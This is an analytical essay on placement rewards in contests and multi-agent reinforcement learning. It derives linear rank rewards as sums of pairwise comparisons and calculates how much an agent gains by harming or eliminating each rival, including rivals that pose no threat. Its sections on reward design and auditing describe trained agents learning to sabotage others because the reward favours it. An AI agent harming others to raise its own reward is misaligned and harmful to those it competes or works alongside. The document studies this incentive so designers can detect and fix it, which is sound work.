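# Placement rewards as sums of pairwise comparisons, and what an agent gains by harming each rival

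## Placement rewards and what it means to harm a rival

A placement reward is a reward that depends only on where a player finishes in a contest. Sports organisers use placement rewards to award prize money, firms use them to promote employees, and engineers sometimes use them to train artificial agents in multiplayer games. A player can increase its reward by improving its own result or by worsening a rival's. How much it gains by harming each rival depends on how much reward the designer assigns to each place. Under some placement rewards, a player gains by harming a rival who never interferes with it and has no chance of winning.

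### Scores, places and rewards

Suppose four players, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, collect coins on a shared map for ten minutes. Ann ends with 60 coins, Ben with 48, Cal with 30 and Dee with 6. A player's score is the number that determines the final order, which here is the number of coins. A score can also be a length of time. *ColosseumRL* (2019), which describes a framework for training agents in games with many players, ranked the agents in one game by when each crashed into a wall. A player's place, or rank, is its position in the final order. It does not depend on the margin, so Cal is third whether Ben beats him by eighteen coins or by one.

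A prize schedule lists the reward for each place, from first to last. A prize gap is the difference in reward between one place and the place below it, so a contest with four contestants has three prize gaps.

A linear placement reward has equal gaps between consecutive places. Scaled to run from 0 for last place to 1 for first, it gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in a contest of four. In general, a player in place *k* of *n* receives (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1), which is the share of its rivals that the player beat. Cal, for example, beat one of three rivals and receives 1/3. Because the reward equals this share, it can be written as a sum of head-to-head comparisons.

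A winner-take-all reward gives 1 for first place and 0 for every other place, so the only gap in reward is between first and second. A last-place penalty gives 0 for last place and 1 for every other place, so the only gap is between the last two places. In *Prizes and incentives* (1983), Nalebuff and Stiglitz concluded that with many contestants, a penalty for the lowest-ranked worker motivates effort better than a prize for the highest-ranked one.

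Two more rewards depend on scores rather than places. An absolute-score reward depends only on the player's own score. A score-difference reward is the player's own score minus its rivals' average score. Nalebuff and Stiglitz studied a closely related scheme, in which a worker's pay depends on the difference between that worker's output and the group's average output.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee |
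|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (coins) | 60 | 48 | 30 | 6 |
| Place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Linear placement reward | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Winner-take-all reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last-place penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute-score reward (one point per coin) | 60 | 48 | 30 | 6 |
| Score-difference reward | 32 | 16 | −8 | −40 |

If Ann had collected 600 coins instead of 60, every placement reward in the table would stay the same, but Cal's score-difference reward would drop from −8 to −188.

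Agents play differently when a designer rewards the final result instead of the running score. *Suphx* (2020) compares a mahjong agent trained on the reward for the whole game with a more basic version. In the last round of one game, the agent held a big lead, discarded its safest tile and finished first. In the same position, the basic version tried to win the round with a discard that put first place at serious risk. Designers also combine the two types of reward. The agents in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) learned from a reward that balances cumulative race time against winning, so only part of it depended directly on beating rivals.

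### Pay by rank and its side effect

Much of the theory of placement rewards comes from the study of wages. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed pay that depends on a worker's rank in an organisation rather than on how much the worker produces. They showed that when workers are risk neutral, pay by rank leads to the same efficient allocation of resources as pay by individual output, and that some risk-averse workers would prefer pay by rank.

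The appeal of placement rewards is clearest when the same luck affects everyone. An employer cannot observe effort, and output is a poor guide to it when a task is unusually easy or hard. But a task that is easy for one worker is probably easy for the others too, so the employer can still learn something from the ranking about who worked. Nalebuff and Stiglitz compare this with grading an exam of unknown difficulty, where a teacher who grades by percentile can use the same scale however hard the exam is.

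These early models assumed that a contestant's actions affect only the contestant's own performance, as Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) point out in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics literature. Nalebuff and Stiglitz did not model effects on rivals either, but they observed in their closing remarks that competitive pay gives workers no reason to cooperate, and even rewards destructive activity that hurts the rival more than the worker who does it.

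Chowdhury and Gürtler credit two economists with being the first to do so. Dye (1984), in *The Trouble with Tournaments*, wrote a three-page critique that also covers handicaps for differences in ability, collusion among workers to limit effort, and the difficulty of naming a winner when output has several dimensions. Later work builds on Lazear (1989), who argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that when pay rests on comparison, a worker can gain by producing more or by making colleagues produce less. He concluded that a firm which pays by comparison should compress its pay scale somewhat, because a smaller difference between winning and losing leaves less to gain from uncooperative behaviour. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, another review of this literature, notes that compression also weakens the reason to work, so total output may rise or fall. *Relative Performance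 Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* adds that pay by comparison gives workers a reason to seek jobs alongside inept colleagues.

The standard model is simple enough to write down. The winner receives *w*₁ and every loser receives a smaller amount *w*₂. If *p* is a contestant's probability of winning and *c* is the cost of everything the contestant does, the expected payoff is

*w*₂ + *p* · (*w*₁ − *w*₂) − *c*.

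Without sabotage, *p* depends only on how much effort each contestant makes. With sabotage, *p* also depends on what each contestant does to each of the others, and *c* also includes the cost of sabotage, which consists of the effort of carrying it out and hiding it and the punishment if it is detected.

Apart from scale, this is a winner-take-all reward. A model with a single prize assumes that a contestant gains nothing by moving from fourth place to third, so its results can't be used to value that move. Under a linear placement reward, the move is worth exactly as much as moving from second to first.

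The question comes up again with learning agents because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward. If lowering a rival's score raises an agent's placement, and the agent happens to find a way to do this, training will tend to reinforce it, whether or not the designer intended it. Rewards of this kind are already in use. One of the tournament formats in *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training AI agents on open-ended tasks, scores each attempt by the share of the other attempts it beats, which is the same as the linear placement reward. However, those attempts are only compared after the fact and do not meet on a shared map.

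### What counts as harm

Harm is any action that lowers a rival's score or removes the rival from the contest. Economists call this sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler quote Lazear's definition, which covers "any (costly) actions" by which one worker adversely affects another's output. Their own definition adds that the act must be deliberate.

The broader definition drops the conditions about what the agent gives up and what it intends. What an agent must give up to harm a rival strongly affects whether it will do so, but it is easier to work out first what the agent gains from the harm and then compare the two. The definition leaves out intention because it is hard to establish in a trained agent, while anyone with a record of the contest can check what happened to the rival's score.

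"Lowers" is most naturally read as a comparison with the score the rival would have had if the agent had acted otherwise. On that reading, withholding information can count as harm. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a review system at Microsoft that ranked employees against each other, under which employees kept information from colleagues to stop them getting ahead in the rankings. Tampering with the record also counts, because the employer ranks workers by their measured performance, and a false report can lower that as effectively as ruined work.

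Many actions both help an agent's own score and lower a rival's. Amegashie separates productive effort, which raises a player's own chances without changing what the others can do, from destructive effort, which raises them by reducing what the others can do. If Cal grabs coins that Ben was about to reach, he adds to his own score and takes from Ben's. If he disables a player who has been stealing from him, he lowers a rival's score and stops his own losses. The value of harming a rival is the rise in the agent's expected reward that the harm causes, not counting what the agent gives up to cause it. The own-score effect is whatever part of that value comes from the agent's own score going up. We separate it because an agent has that part of the motive even when nobody compares it with other agents.

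Harming a rival and cheating overlap, but each can occur without the other. A cheat often breaks the rules to improve his own performance, as an athlete does by taking banned drugs, which need not make any rival perform worse. A contestant can also harm a rival within the rules, as political candidates do when they run negative advertisements. As an example of an act that is both, Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Sonny Liston, who allegedly put a banned substance on his gloves that irritated Muhammad Ali's eyes during a heavyweight title fight.

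Punishment and nastiness differ from sabotage in motive. People punish because somebody has broken a norm or behaved unfairly, often with no expectation of material gain. Nastiness is destruction for its own sake, which experimenters have studied in games where people can destroy each other's money. People sabotage a rival for material gain, to improve their own chance of winning. The three can look identical from the outside, and Chowdhury and Gürtler concede that the distinction between punishment and sabotage disappears when a powerful party sets the norm. They count the house arrest of Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party won 59% of the vote in Burma in 1990, as sabotage that the junta presented as punishment.

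An auditor needs to know why an agent harms its rivals, because the motive determines the fix. If the agent does so because harming rivals increases its reward, changing the reward should remove the incentive. Nobody gives an agent trained from scratch on placement alone a norm to enforce or a taste for destruction, so it makes sense to check the reward first. I would be slower to rule out those two motives in an agent that had already learned from human behaviour.

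### Three meanings of "poses no threat"

Whether an agent with a placement reward will spare a rival that poses no threat depends on what "no threat" means, and people use the phrase for at least three situations. The agent in this example is Cal, who is in third place with 30 coins.

**The rival does not damage the agent.** Suppose Ben spends the whole contest on the far side of the map, collecting coins that Cal could never have reached, and finishes ahead of Cal. Ben is a bystander rival, meaning that he neither lowers Cal's score nor competes with him for resources. If Cal finds a way to cut Ben's total from 48 coins to 24, Cal moves up to second place and his linear placement reward rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so he gains by harming a bystander. His absolute-score reward stays at 30.

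**The rival cannot finish first.** Suppose Ann is certain to beat Ben whatever Cal does to Ben. Under a winner-take-all reward, Cal then gains nothing by harming Ben, since he must still beat Ann to win the only prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler argue more generally that a contestant who believes one rival will beat all the others has reason to sabotage only that rival. The argument fails under the linear reward, because Cal gains the same 1/3 by getting past Ben whether or not Ben had a chance of winning.

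**The rival cannot finish ahead of the agent.** Suppose Dee, who has 6 coins, cannot catch Cal. Lowering her score then cannot improve Cal's place under any prize schedule, unless the harm has side effects, such as stopping her from stealing Cal's coins or helping Ben. Under a score-difference reward, however, every three coins Dee loses add one point to Cal's reward, no matter how far behind she already is.

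Ties aside, a rival who cannot finish ahead of the agent cannot finish first. But a rival who cannot finish first may still finish ahead of the agent, as Ben shows. Whether a rival damages the agent is a separate matter, since Dee could spend ten minutes robbing Cal and still come last.

These examples also depend on the word "cannot". Halfway through a real contest, Dee may be far behind and still have some chance of overtaking Cal, so under the linear reward Cal gains something from a harm that removes that chance. How much he gains depends on how likely the harm is to change the order in which the two finish.

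## Writing a placement reward as a sum of pairwise comparisons

Under the linear placement reward, finishing ahead of Ben adds 1/3 to Cal's reward, however Cal fares against Ann and Dee. The reward is a sum with one term for each rival, and each term depends only on whether Cal finished ahead of that rival. In contests with three or more players, only linear prize schedules have this property.

### From place to rivals beaten

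In a contest of *n* players with no tied scores, let *H* be the number of rivals who score higher than a given player and *B* the number who score lower. The player's place is *H* + 1. Since every rival scores either higher or lower, *H* + *B* = *n* − 1.

The linear placement reward for place *k* is (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1). Since *k* = 1 + *H*,

(*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1) = (*n* − 1 − *H*)/(*n* − 1) = *B*/(*n* − 1).

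The last step is to count *B* one rival at a time. Let *w*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if player *i* has a higher score than player *j*, and 0 otherwise. Player *i*'s reward is then

*R*ᵢ = (1/(*n* − 1)) × (the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ over every rival *j*).

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal play a shorter game without Dee and finish with 12, 9 and 4 coins. Each has two rivals, so each win is worth 1/2.

| Comparison | Ann | Ben | Cal |
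|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (12) and Ben (9) | 1/2 | 0 | |
| Ann (12) and Cal (4) | 1/2 | | 0 |
| Ben (9) and Cal (4) | | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total reward | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The totals match the prizes for first, second and third place, even though the calculation doesn't use anyone's place. Each row depends on only two scores. If Ben had finished with 5 coins instead of 9, every row would stay the same. If he had finished with 3, only the last row would change, giving Cal the 1/2 that Ben has now. Ann would still receive 1.

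In this formula, *n* is the number of players who started, which matters when players can drop out. In the earlier game of four, Cal beat only Dee and received 1/3. If somebody knocks Dee out and the designer's code deletes her before counting, Cal has beaten neither of his two remaining rivals, and his reward falls to 0. If the code ranks her last instead, he keeps his 1/3. The rest of the derivation assumes that a player who drops out still counts as a rival and ranks below those who stay in.

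### Wins, losses and ties

Another version of the reward gives +1 for each win and −1 for each loss, again divided by *n* − 1:

*Z*ᵢ = (*B* − *H*)/(*n* − 1) = 2*R*ᵢ − 1.

Ann, Ben and Cal then receive 1, 0 and −1. These rewards always sum to zero, because each pair adds as much to one player's reward as it subtracts from the other's. In the first version, the rewards sum to *n*/2, because there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and each adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the winner's reward.

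An agent that maximises expected reward has the same preferences under both versions if only placement is rewarded. If the designer adds another term, such as a small penalty for every move, the choice of version matters. Each place is worth twice as much in the second version, so the same penalty counts for half as much relative to placement.

Because the total is fixed, players who spend effort on overtaking each other gain nothing as a group. *Ranking Games that have Competitiveness-based Strategies* (Goldberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two players and a prize worth 1, which they split if they tie. Each player can choose a low score at no cost or a high score at a cost of slightly less than 1/2. The high score is better whatever the other player does, so both choose it, tie, and keep almost nothing. If both had chosen the low score, each would have kept 1/2.

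The reward needs a rule for ties. Suppose Ben and Cal both finish with 4 coins behind Ann. Code that computes a player's place as one more than the number of rivals with a higher score puts both of them second and gives each 1/2, so a tie counts as a win. Code that counts only outright wins gives both of them 0, so a tie counts as a loss. Goldberg and colleagues adopt the usual assumption in the economics of contests, that tied players share the prizes for the places they occupy. Ben and Cal occupy second and third place, with prizes of 1/2 and 0, so each receives 1/4.

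Half credit for each tie gives the same answer. Ben has no wins and one tie, which makes (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4. To see that this always works, suppose *m* players tie and each of them beats *b* other rivals. The prizes they share rise in equal steps from *b*/(*n* − 1) to (*b* + *m* − 1)/(*n* − 1), so the average lies halfway between the two:

(*b* + (*m* − 1)/2)/(*n* − 1).

That is the reward for *b* wins and *m* − 1 half wins. In the version with +1 and −1, a tie counts as 0.

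### Why the prize gaps must be equal

To prove that only equal gaps allow such a sum, we start with a placement reward of any shape and suppose it equals a fixed amount plus one term per rival. Each term takes one value if the agent beats that rival and another if it loses to that rival. The terms for different rivals may differ in size.

Suppose the agent is last and Ben is just above it. If Ben moves to just below the agent and everyone else stays where they are, the agent climbs one place, so its reward rises by the gap between the prizes for the last two places. Only Ben's term in the sum has changed, so that gap must equal the difference between the two values of Ben's term.

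Next, the agent starts ahead of one other rival. When Ben drops below it, the agent moves from second-last to third-last, and its reward rises by the next gap up. Ben's term changes by the same amount as before, so the two gaps are equal. Repeating this with two rivals already beaten, then three, and so on up to everyone except Ben, shows that all *n* − 1 gaps are equal. Replacing Ben with Ann gives the same gap, so every rival must count equally, even though the proof did not assume it.

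The proof requires that the players can finish in any order. It still holds if each term depends on the margin as well as on who won, because we can move Ben between the same two scores every time.

A contest of three shows what goes wrong when the gaps differ. Let the prizes be 1, *x* and 0, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ record whether the agent beat its first and second rival. The reward is

*x*(*w*₁ + *w*₂) + (1 − 2*x*)*w*₁*w*₂.

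The second part depends on both comparisons at once, and it disappears only when *x* = 1/2.

Equal gaps also imply a particular attitude to risk. Brandt, Fischer and colleagues point out in *Ranking Games* (2008) that one player may prefer a certain second place to an even chance of first or third, while another may not. An agent trained on the linear reward should have no preference, since both options are worth 1/2 on average. A designer who wants the agent to play safe for second, or to gamble on first, needs unequal gaps, and the reward can then no longer be written as a sum of pairwise comparisons.

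An auditor can test an unfamiliar reward function with the steps of the proof. The auditor gives the function a set of final scores, moves one rival from just above the agent to just below it, and records the change in reward. The auditor then repeats this with different numbers of rivals already beaten. If the changes differ, the reward cannot be written as a sum of pairwise comparisons.

### Winner-take-all as a product

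A winner-take-all reward multiplies the comparisons instead of adding them. A player receives the product of *w*ᵢⱼ over all its rivals, which is 1 if it beats them all and 0 otherwise. With scores of 12, 9 and 4, Ann receives 1 × 1 = 1, Ben receives 0 × 1 = 0 and Cal receives 0 × 0 = 0. Ben's win over Cal doesn't raise his reward because he lost to Ann. The last-place penalty equals 1 minus a similar product, in which each loss counts as 1 and each win as 0.

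Ties are harder to handle with a product. If three players tie for first and share a single prize, each should receive 1/3, but multiplying a player's half credits for its two ties gives 1/4.

The difference between adding and multiplying matters most when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose Cal has an even chance of beating Ann and an even chance of beating Ben. His expected linear reward is 1/2 whether or not the two comparisons are related, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. His expected winner-take-all reward is the probability that he beats both, which does depend on how the comparisons are related. It is 1/4 if they are independent, 1/2 if he always beats both or neither, and 0 if he always beats exactly one. So an auditor who knows only how often an agent beats each rival can calculate its expected linear reward, but not its expected winner-take-all reward.

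Goldberg and colleagues use a product of this kind to study contests with a single prize. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, which may be random, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Their players choose independently, so the chance that a given score wins the prize is the product of each rival's chance of choosing a lower score.

They prove that if ties are impossible and every action costs less than the prize, only one player has a positive expected payoff in equilibrium. Each player has a lowest score that it ever chooses, and one player, A, has the highest of these. Any other player that chooses its own lowest score is certain to lose to A, so one factor in the product is 0 and the player wins nothing. In equilibrium, a player who chooses at random must expect the same payoff from every score it uses, so no player except A can expect a profit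 from any of its scores. Nor can it expect a loss, because it always has a free option. The argument fails under the linear reward, because certain defeat by one rival reduces the reward by only 1/(*n* − 1) and the player still collects for every other rival it beats.

Rewards in working code are often closer to the product of pairwise comparisons than to their sum. Battlesnake is a game in which snakes on a shared grid try to outlive one another. The standard reward in hisss, a Python package for the game, gives a negative final reward to each snake that dies and a positive one to the last survivor. If the penalty is the same for early and late deaths, outliving one more rival adds nothing to a snake's final reward unless it outlives them all. The package can also give a constant reward for each turn a snake survives, but this depends only on the snake's own survival time. To turn the final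 reward into a linear placement reward, a designer would compare the turn on which the snake died with the turn on which each rival died, and give half credit when two die together.

### When the contest also splits into pairs

In some contests, the players' decisions split into pairs as well as the reward, and Goldberg and colleagues show that an equilibrium is then much easier to find. They assume that each player's score depends only on that player's own action. Their example is athletes training for a race. Training takes time and effort and makes an athlete faster, but it does not slow anyone else down. The prize for place *k* is *a* − *kb*, where *a* and *b* are constants, so consecutive prizes differ by *b*. A player's payoff is its prize minus the cost of its effort.

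They rewrite this contest as a polymatrix game, where each player plays a separate two-player game against each of its neighbours in a network. A player must use the same action in all of its games, and its payoff is the total. Here the network links every pair of players. In each two-player game, the player with the lower score loses *b* and the other player's payoff is 0. The two payoffs always add up to −*b*, so any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

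There is also one extra player, which Goldberg and colleagues call "nature". It has only one action available, and it pays each player *a* − *b* minus the cost of that player's effort. A player in place *k* has lost *b* to each of the *k* − 1 rivals ahead of it, so its total is

(*a* − *b*) − (*k* − 1)*b* − cost = *a* − *kb* − cost,

which is the payoff in the original contest. For the game with scores of 12, 9 and 4, *a* is 3/2 and *b* is 1/2. Everyone starts with 1 from nature, less the cost of effort. Ben then loses 1/2 to Ann, and Cal loses 1/2 to each of the others. The earlier sum began at 0 and added something for each rival behind, while this one begins at the first prize and subtracts something for each rival ahead.

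The game includes nature as a player because the other players' payoffs do not add up to a constant. An athlete's effort lowers their own payoff without raising a rival's. Brandt and colleagues note that any game becomes constant-sum if one adds a player who absorbs the difference, an idea they credit to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Since this works for any game, adding nature cannot by itself explain why the contest is easy to solve. The useful feature is that each comparison involves the actions of only two players.

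Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had already found an efficient algorithm for polymatrix games in which every two-player game is zero-sum, and it still works when the payoffs are shifted by a constant. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that, for any number of players and actions, a Nash equilibrium of a contest with equal prize gaps and no ties can be computed in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. For other prize schedules, their exact methods cover narrower cases, such as two players who cannot tie, or many players who all choose between the same two scores. They also give methods for finding approximate equilibria when the number of actions is fixed, or when the numbers of players and prizes are fixed. They do not prove that the remaining cases are hard, so efficient algorithms may also exist for contests with unequal gaps.

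An equilibrium predicts how much effort the players will put in. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that designers use such predictions to decide how to divide the prizes.

### When players can change each other's scores

Brandt and colleagues reached the opposite result for a larger class of contests, which they call ranking games. In a ranking game, the players' actions determine the finishing order by any rule. First place is worth 1, last place is worth 0, and a better place is never worth less than a worse one. An equilibrium can be found in polynomial time when there are two players, but finding one is PPAD-hard when there are more, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient way to find it. The hardness result holds for every prize schedule they allow, including the equally spaced 1, 1/2 and 0.

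The difference in difficulty between the two classes must therefore come from how actions produce the finishing order, not from the prizes. An example from Brandt and colleagues shows this. Alice, Bob and Charlie each decide whether to raise a hand. Alice wins if the number of raised hands is odd, Bob wins if it is two, and Charlie wins if nobody raises a hand. Suppose Alice raises hers and Bob does not. Alice beats Bob if Charlie keeps his hand down, because one hand is up, but Bob beats Alice if Charlie raises his, because two are. The comparison between Alice and Bob depends on what Charlie does, so it is not a game between the two of them.

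The proof of hardness relies on the same freedom. It starts from a two-player game in which each player receives either 0 or 1, and adds a third player who has only one action and so never makes a choice. The first two players' actions then fix the finishing order of all three. With prizes of 1, 1/2 and 0, the conversion works like this:

| Original payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Finishing order | New reward for player 1 | New reward for player 2 |
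|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 3, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Player 1 now receives 1/2 instead of 0, and still receives 1 where it did before. Player 2's rewards have not changed. Both players therefore have the same preferences as before, and any equilibrium of the new game gives an equilibrium of the old one. The table leaves out the case where both players receive 1, because neither could do better and the equilibrium is obvious. Finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game was already known to be PPAD-hard, and games with payoffs of 0 and 1 are no easier. An efficient method for three-player ranking games would also solve these two-player games.

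In every row of the table, player 1 receives 1/2 for each rival it beats, as in the pairwise sum. But whether it beats the third player depends on player 2's action as well as its own. The third player does nothing, and finishes first, second or last depending on what the other two do.

Harm has the same effect on a contest. Suppose Ben cuts Ann's total from 12 coins to 2. Cal, with 4 coins, now finishes ahead of Ann and gains 1/2, although neither of them has done anything differently. Cal's reward is still the sum of his two comparisons, but his comparison with Ann now depends on Ben's action too. The contest is therefore no longer a network of two-player games, and the efficient algorithm no longer applies. On a shared map this happens even without sabotage, because Ann and Cal cannot collect a coin that Ben has picked up.

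Some contests with harm may still be solvable, because a hardness result concerns the worst cases in a class. Goldberg and colleagues remark that the games behind such results are highly artificial. A particular coin game may be simple enough to solve in some other way, but the equal prize gaps no longer guarantee that it can be solved. An auditor can still use the pairwise sum to work out what one harm is worth to an agent if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. To learn how the others would respond, the auditor has to watch or simulate the whole contest.

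## Calculating what harming one rival is worth

The linear placement reward is a sum with one term per rival, so a harm that lowers only Ben's score can change only Ben's term. To value the harm, an auditor needs to know how likely it is to change the order in which Ben and the agent finish, but does not need the other players' scores.

### The order-change formula

Suppose agent *i* and rival *j* play the same contest twice with the same luck, once without the harm and once with it. The agent scores *S*ᵢ both times. The rival scores *S*ⱼ without the harm and a lower number, *S*ⱼ′, with it. The agent's reward from being compared with this rival depends on where *S*ᵢ lies relative to *S*ⱼ and *S*ⱼ′.

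| Agent's score | Reward without the harm | Reward with the harm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above *S*ⱼ | 1/(*n* − 1) | 1/(*n* − 1) | 0 |
| Between *S*ⱼ′ and *S*ⱼ | 0 | 1/(*n* − 1) | 1/(*n* − 1) |
| Below *S*ⱼ′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gains only in the middle row. Averaging over luck gives

value of harming *j* = P(*S*ⱼ′ < *S*ᵢ < *S*ⱼ) / (*n* − 1).

The probability on the right is the order-change probability, the chance that the harm moves the rival from ahead of the agent to behind it. Drugov and Ryvkin (2025), in *Robust Tournaments*, describe the incentive to work similarly. Extra effort benefits a worker to the extent that it moves them past a competitor, and the reward for passing is the gap between two adjacent prizes. Under the linear reward, that gap is always 1/(*n* − 1), so the reward for passing a rival doesn't depend on the agent's place.

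The order-change probability equals the fall in the rival's chance of finishing ahead. An auditor can't replay a real contest with the same luck, but can estimate this fall by comparing how often the rival finishes ahead in two separate batches of contests, one with the harm and one without. The difference between the batches still gives the right value if the harm sometimes backfires and raises the rival's score. If ties earn half credit, each tie counts as half a finish ahead.

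The formula leaves out what the harm costs the agent, and it assumes that everyone else plays as before.

### Small harms and elimination

Suppose the harm takes *h* points from the rival. It changes the order only if the rival would otherwise have finished ahead by less than *h*. Let *g*ⱼ(0) be the probability density of the score difference *S*ⱼ − *S*ᵢ at zero, which measures how likely the two are to finish almost level. When *h* is small,

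value of harming *j* ≈ *h* × *g*ⱼ(0) / (*n* − 1).

Places change in jumps, but every point a rival loses still slightly improves the agent's expected place. Taylor, Robertson and colleagues (2011) dealt with the same difficulty in *Optimization of Discontinuous Rank Metrics*, a patent on training search engines. A small change in a document's score changes the ranking only if one document passes another. They replaced each fixed score with a normal distribution around it, so that a document's expected rank changes smoothly with its score. Luck has the same effect in a contest, because the agent cannot foresee the exact scores.

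Lazear and Rosen used the same density to calculate how hard people will work. In their two-worker model, one worker's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two average outputs, and an extra unit of output raises that chance by the density of the difference in luck. Taking a unit from the rival raises the chance equally, because it changes the difference in outputs by the same amount. Drugov and Ryvkin write that, in general, marginal incentives "arise from near ties".

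Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, applies this reasoning to sabotage aimed at particular people. He holds the saboteur's luck fixed. Destroying one unit of a rival's output then raises the chance of beating that rival by the density of the rival's luck at the point where the two would tie. Averaging over the saboteur's luck gives *g*ⱼ(0). Münster's contest has a single prize, so he must also multiply by the chance of beating everyone else, a factor the linear reward does not have.

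Elimination is the largest possible harm. As before, a player who drops out ranks below those who stay in. Eliminating a rival therefore changes the order whenever that rival would have finished ahead of the agent, by any margin:

value of eliminating *j* = P(*S*ⱼ > *S*ᵢ) / (*n* − 1).

### An example with normal noise

Let Ann be the agent this time. Her expected score is 50, and her rivals' expected scores are 60 for Ben, 48 for Cal and 30 for Dee. Each player's actual score differs from the expected one by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. Ann can take 5 points from one rival.

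The difference between Cal's score and Ann's has an expected value of 48 − 50 = −2 and a variance of 10² + 10² = 200, so its standard deviation is about 14.14. Cal's chance of finishing ahead of Ann is Φ(−2/14.14) = 0.4438, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. After he loses 5 points, the expected difference is −7 and his chance falls to Φ(−7/14.14) = 0.3103. The order-change probability is 0.4438 − 0.3103 = 0.1335, and dividing by 3 gives 0.0445.

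The same steps give the other two columns, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

| | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| Chance of finishing ahead of Ann | 0.7602 | 0.4438 | 0.0786 |
| The same chance after losing 5 points | 0.6382 | 0.3103 | 0.0385 |
| Order-change probability | 0.1221 | 0.1335 | 0.0401 |
| Value to Ann of the harm | 0.0407 | 0.0445 | 0.0134 |

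Ann's best target is Cal, whom she already expects to beat, rather than Ben, the likely leader. Cal's expected score is only 2 points from hers, so a 5-point change is more likely to decide whether she beats Cal than whether she beats Ben.

Taylor and colleagues calculate a document's expected rank by adding up its chances of being beaten. For Ann, those chances sum to 1.283, so without any harm she expects to beat 3 − 1.283 = 1.717 rivals, for a reward of 0.572. Harming Cal raises her expected reward to 0.617.

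The density formula gives 0.0366 for Ben, 0.0465 for Cal and 0.0173 for Dee. These values are in the right order, but Ben's is too low and the other two are too high because the formula treats the density as constant over the 5 points. The density actually rises as Ben loses points and gets closer to Ann, and falls as Cal or Dee loses points and gets further from her.

For the same reason, the best target depends on the size of the harm.

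| Harm | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0075 | 0.0093 | 0.0033 |
| 5 points | 0.0407 | 0.0445 | 0.0134 |
| 10 points | 0.0867 | 0.0819 | 0.0206 |
| Elimination | 0.2534 | 0.1479 | 0.0262 |

Ann gains more by harming Cal if the harm is smaller than 8 points, and more by harming Ben if it is larger. At exactly 8 points, the two harms are worth the same to her. An 8-point harm moves Ann ahead of a rival only if the rival would otherwise have beaten her by less than 8 points. Ben is expected to finish 10 points ahead of Ann, so this happens if luck cuts his lead by 2 to 10 points. Cal is expected to finish 2 points behind her, so it happens if luck moves him up by 2 to 10 points relative to her. With normal noise, these two outcomes are equally likely.

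An agent that chooses one 5-point harm at a time can therefore miss a better combination. Ann would harm Cal first, gaining 0.0445. Harming Cal again would add only 0.0374, so she would harm Ben next, gaining 0.0407 for a total of 0.0852. Harming Ben twice would have gained her 0.0867, because the second harm to Ben is worth more than the first.

The value of harming a rival also depends on the amount of noise. If noise accumulates evenly over the contest, the standard deviation of the remaining noise with a quarter of the time left is half what it was at the start. The next table shows the value of a 5-point harm at three levels of noise, with the expected final scores unchanged.

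| Standard deviation of the score difference | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.3 (twice the noise) | 0.0227 | 0.0232 | 0.0171 |
| 14.1 (as above) | 0.0407 | 0.0445 | 0.0134 |
| 7.1 (a quarter of the time left) | 0.0537 | 0.0758 | 0.0007 |

When luck largely decides the outcome, harming any one of the three rivals is worth nearly the same to the agent. Late in a close contest, almost all the value comes from harming rivals whose scores are near the agent's. Luck that affects two players equally cancels out of the difference between their scores, so it has the same effect as less noise.

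### Why the nearest rival comes first

For a small harm, the density formula ranks rivals by how likely they are to finish level with the agent. With normal noise of equal size, the rival closest to the agent in expected score ranks first, whether ahead or behind. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) derives a version of this for three contestants. When the two prize gaps are equal, the terms for the chance of winning outright cancel. The choice between two targets then depends only on the difference between two densities, so the weaker rival can be the better target.

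Huang and colleagues also claim that the shape of the noise can determine which rival a contestant should sabotage. They conclude that it should be the weaker rival if larger values of luck are always more likely than smaller ones, and the stronger rival if larger values are always less likely. Their proof compares the two densities at every value of luck, but that step fails at the edge of the range, where one density drops to zero.

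Exponential noise shows the problem, because its density falls over its whole range. Suppose everyone's luck is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10, and the expected scores are unchanged. The density of the score difference at zero is 0.05 × e^(−distance/10), where distance is the gap between the expected scores. This density is 0.018 for Ben and 0.041 for Cal, so Cal, the weaker rival, is again the better target for a small harm.

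### Rivals who never touch the agent

Every figure in the tables would stay the same if Ann had no contact with her rivals. Ben, Cal and Dee could each collect coins on a separate island that Ann cannot reach, and never take a coin from her. All three would then be bystander rivals, but Ann would still gain 0.0445 by taking 5 points from Cal and 0.2534 by eliminating Ben.

Her own expected score stays at 50, so all of this value comes from the comparison. Under this reward, attacking a peaceful rival raises an agent's expected reward even if the agent knows the rival is harmless. A designer who sees such an attack therefore cannot conclude that the agent mistook the rival for a threat.

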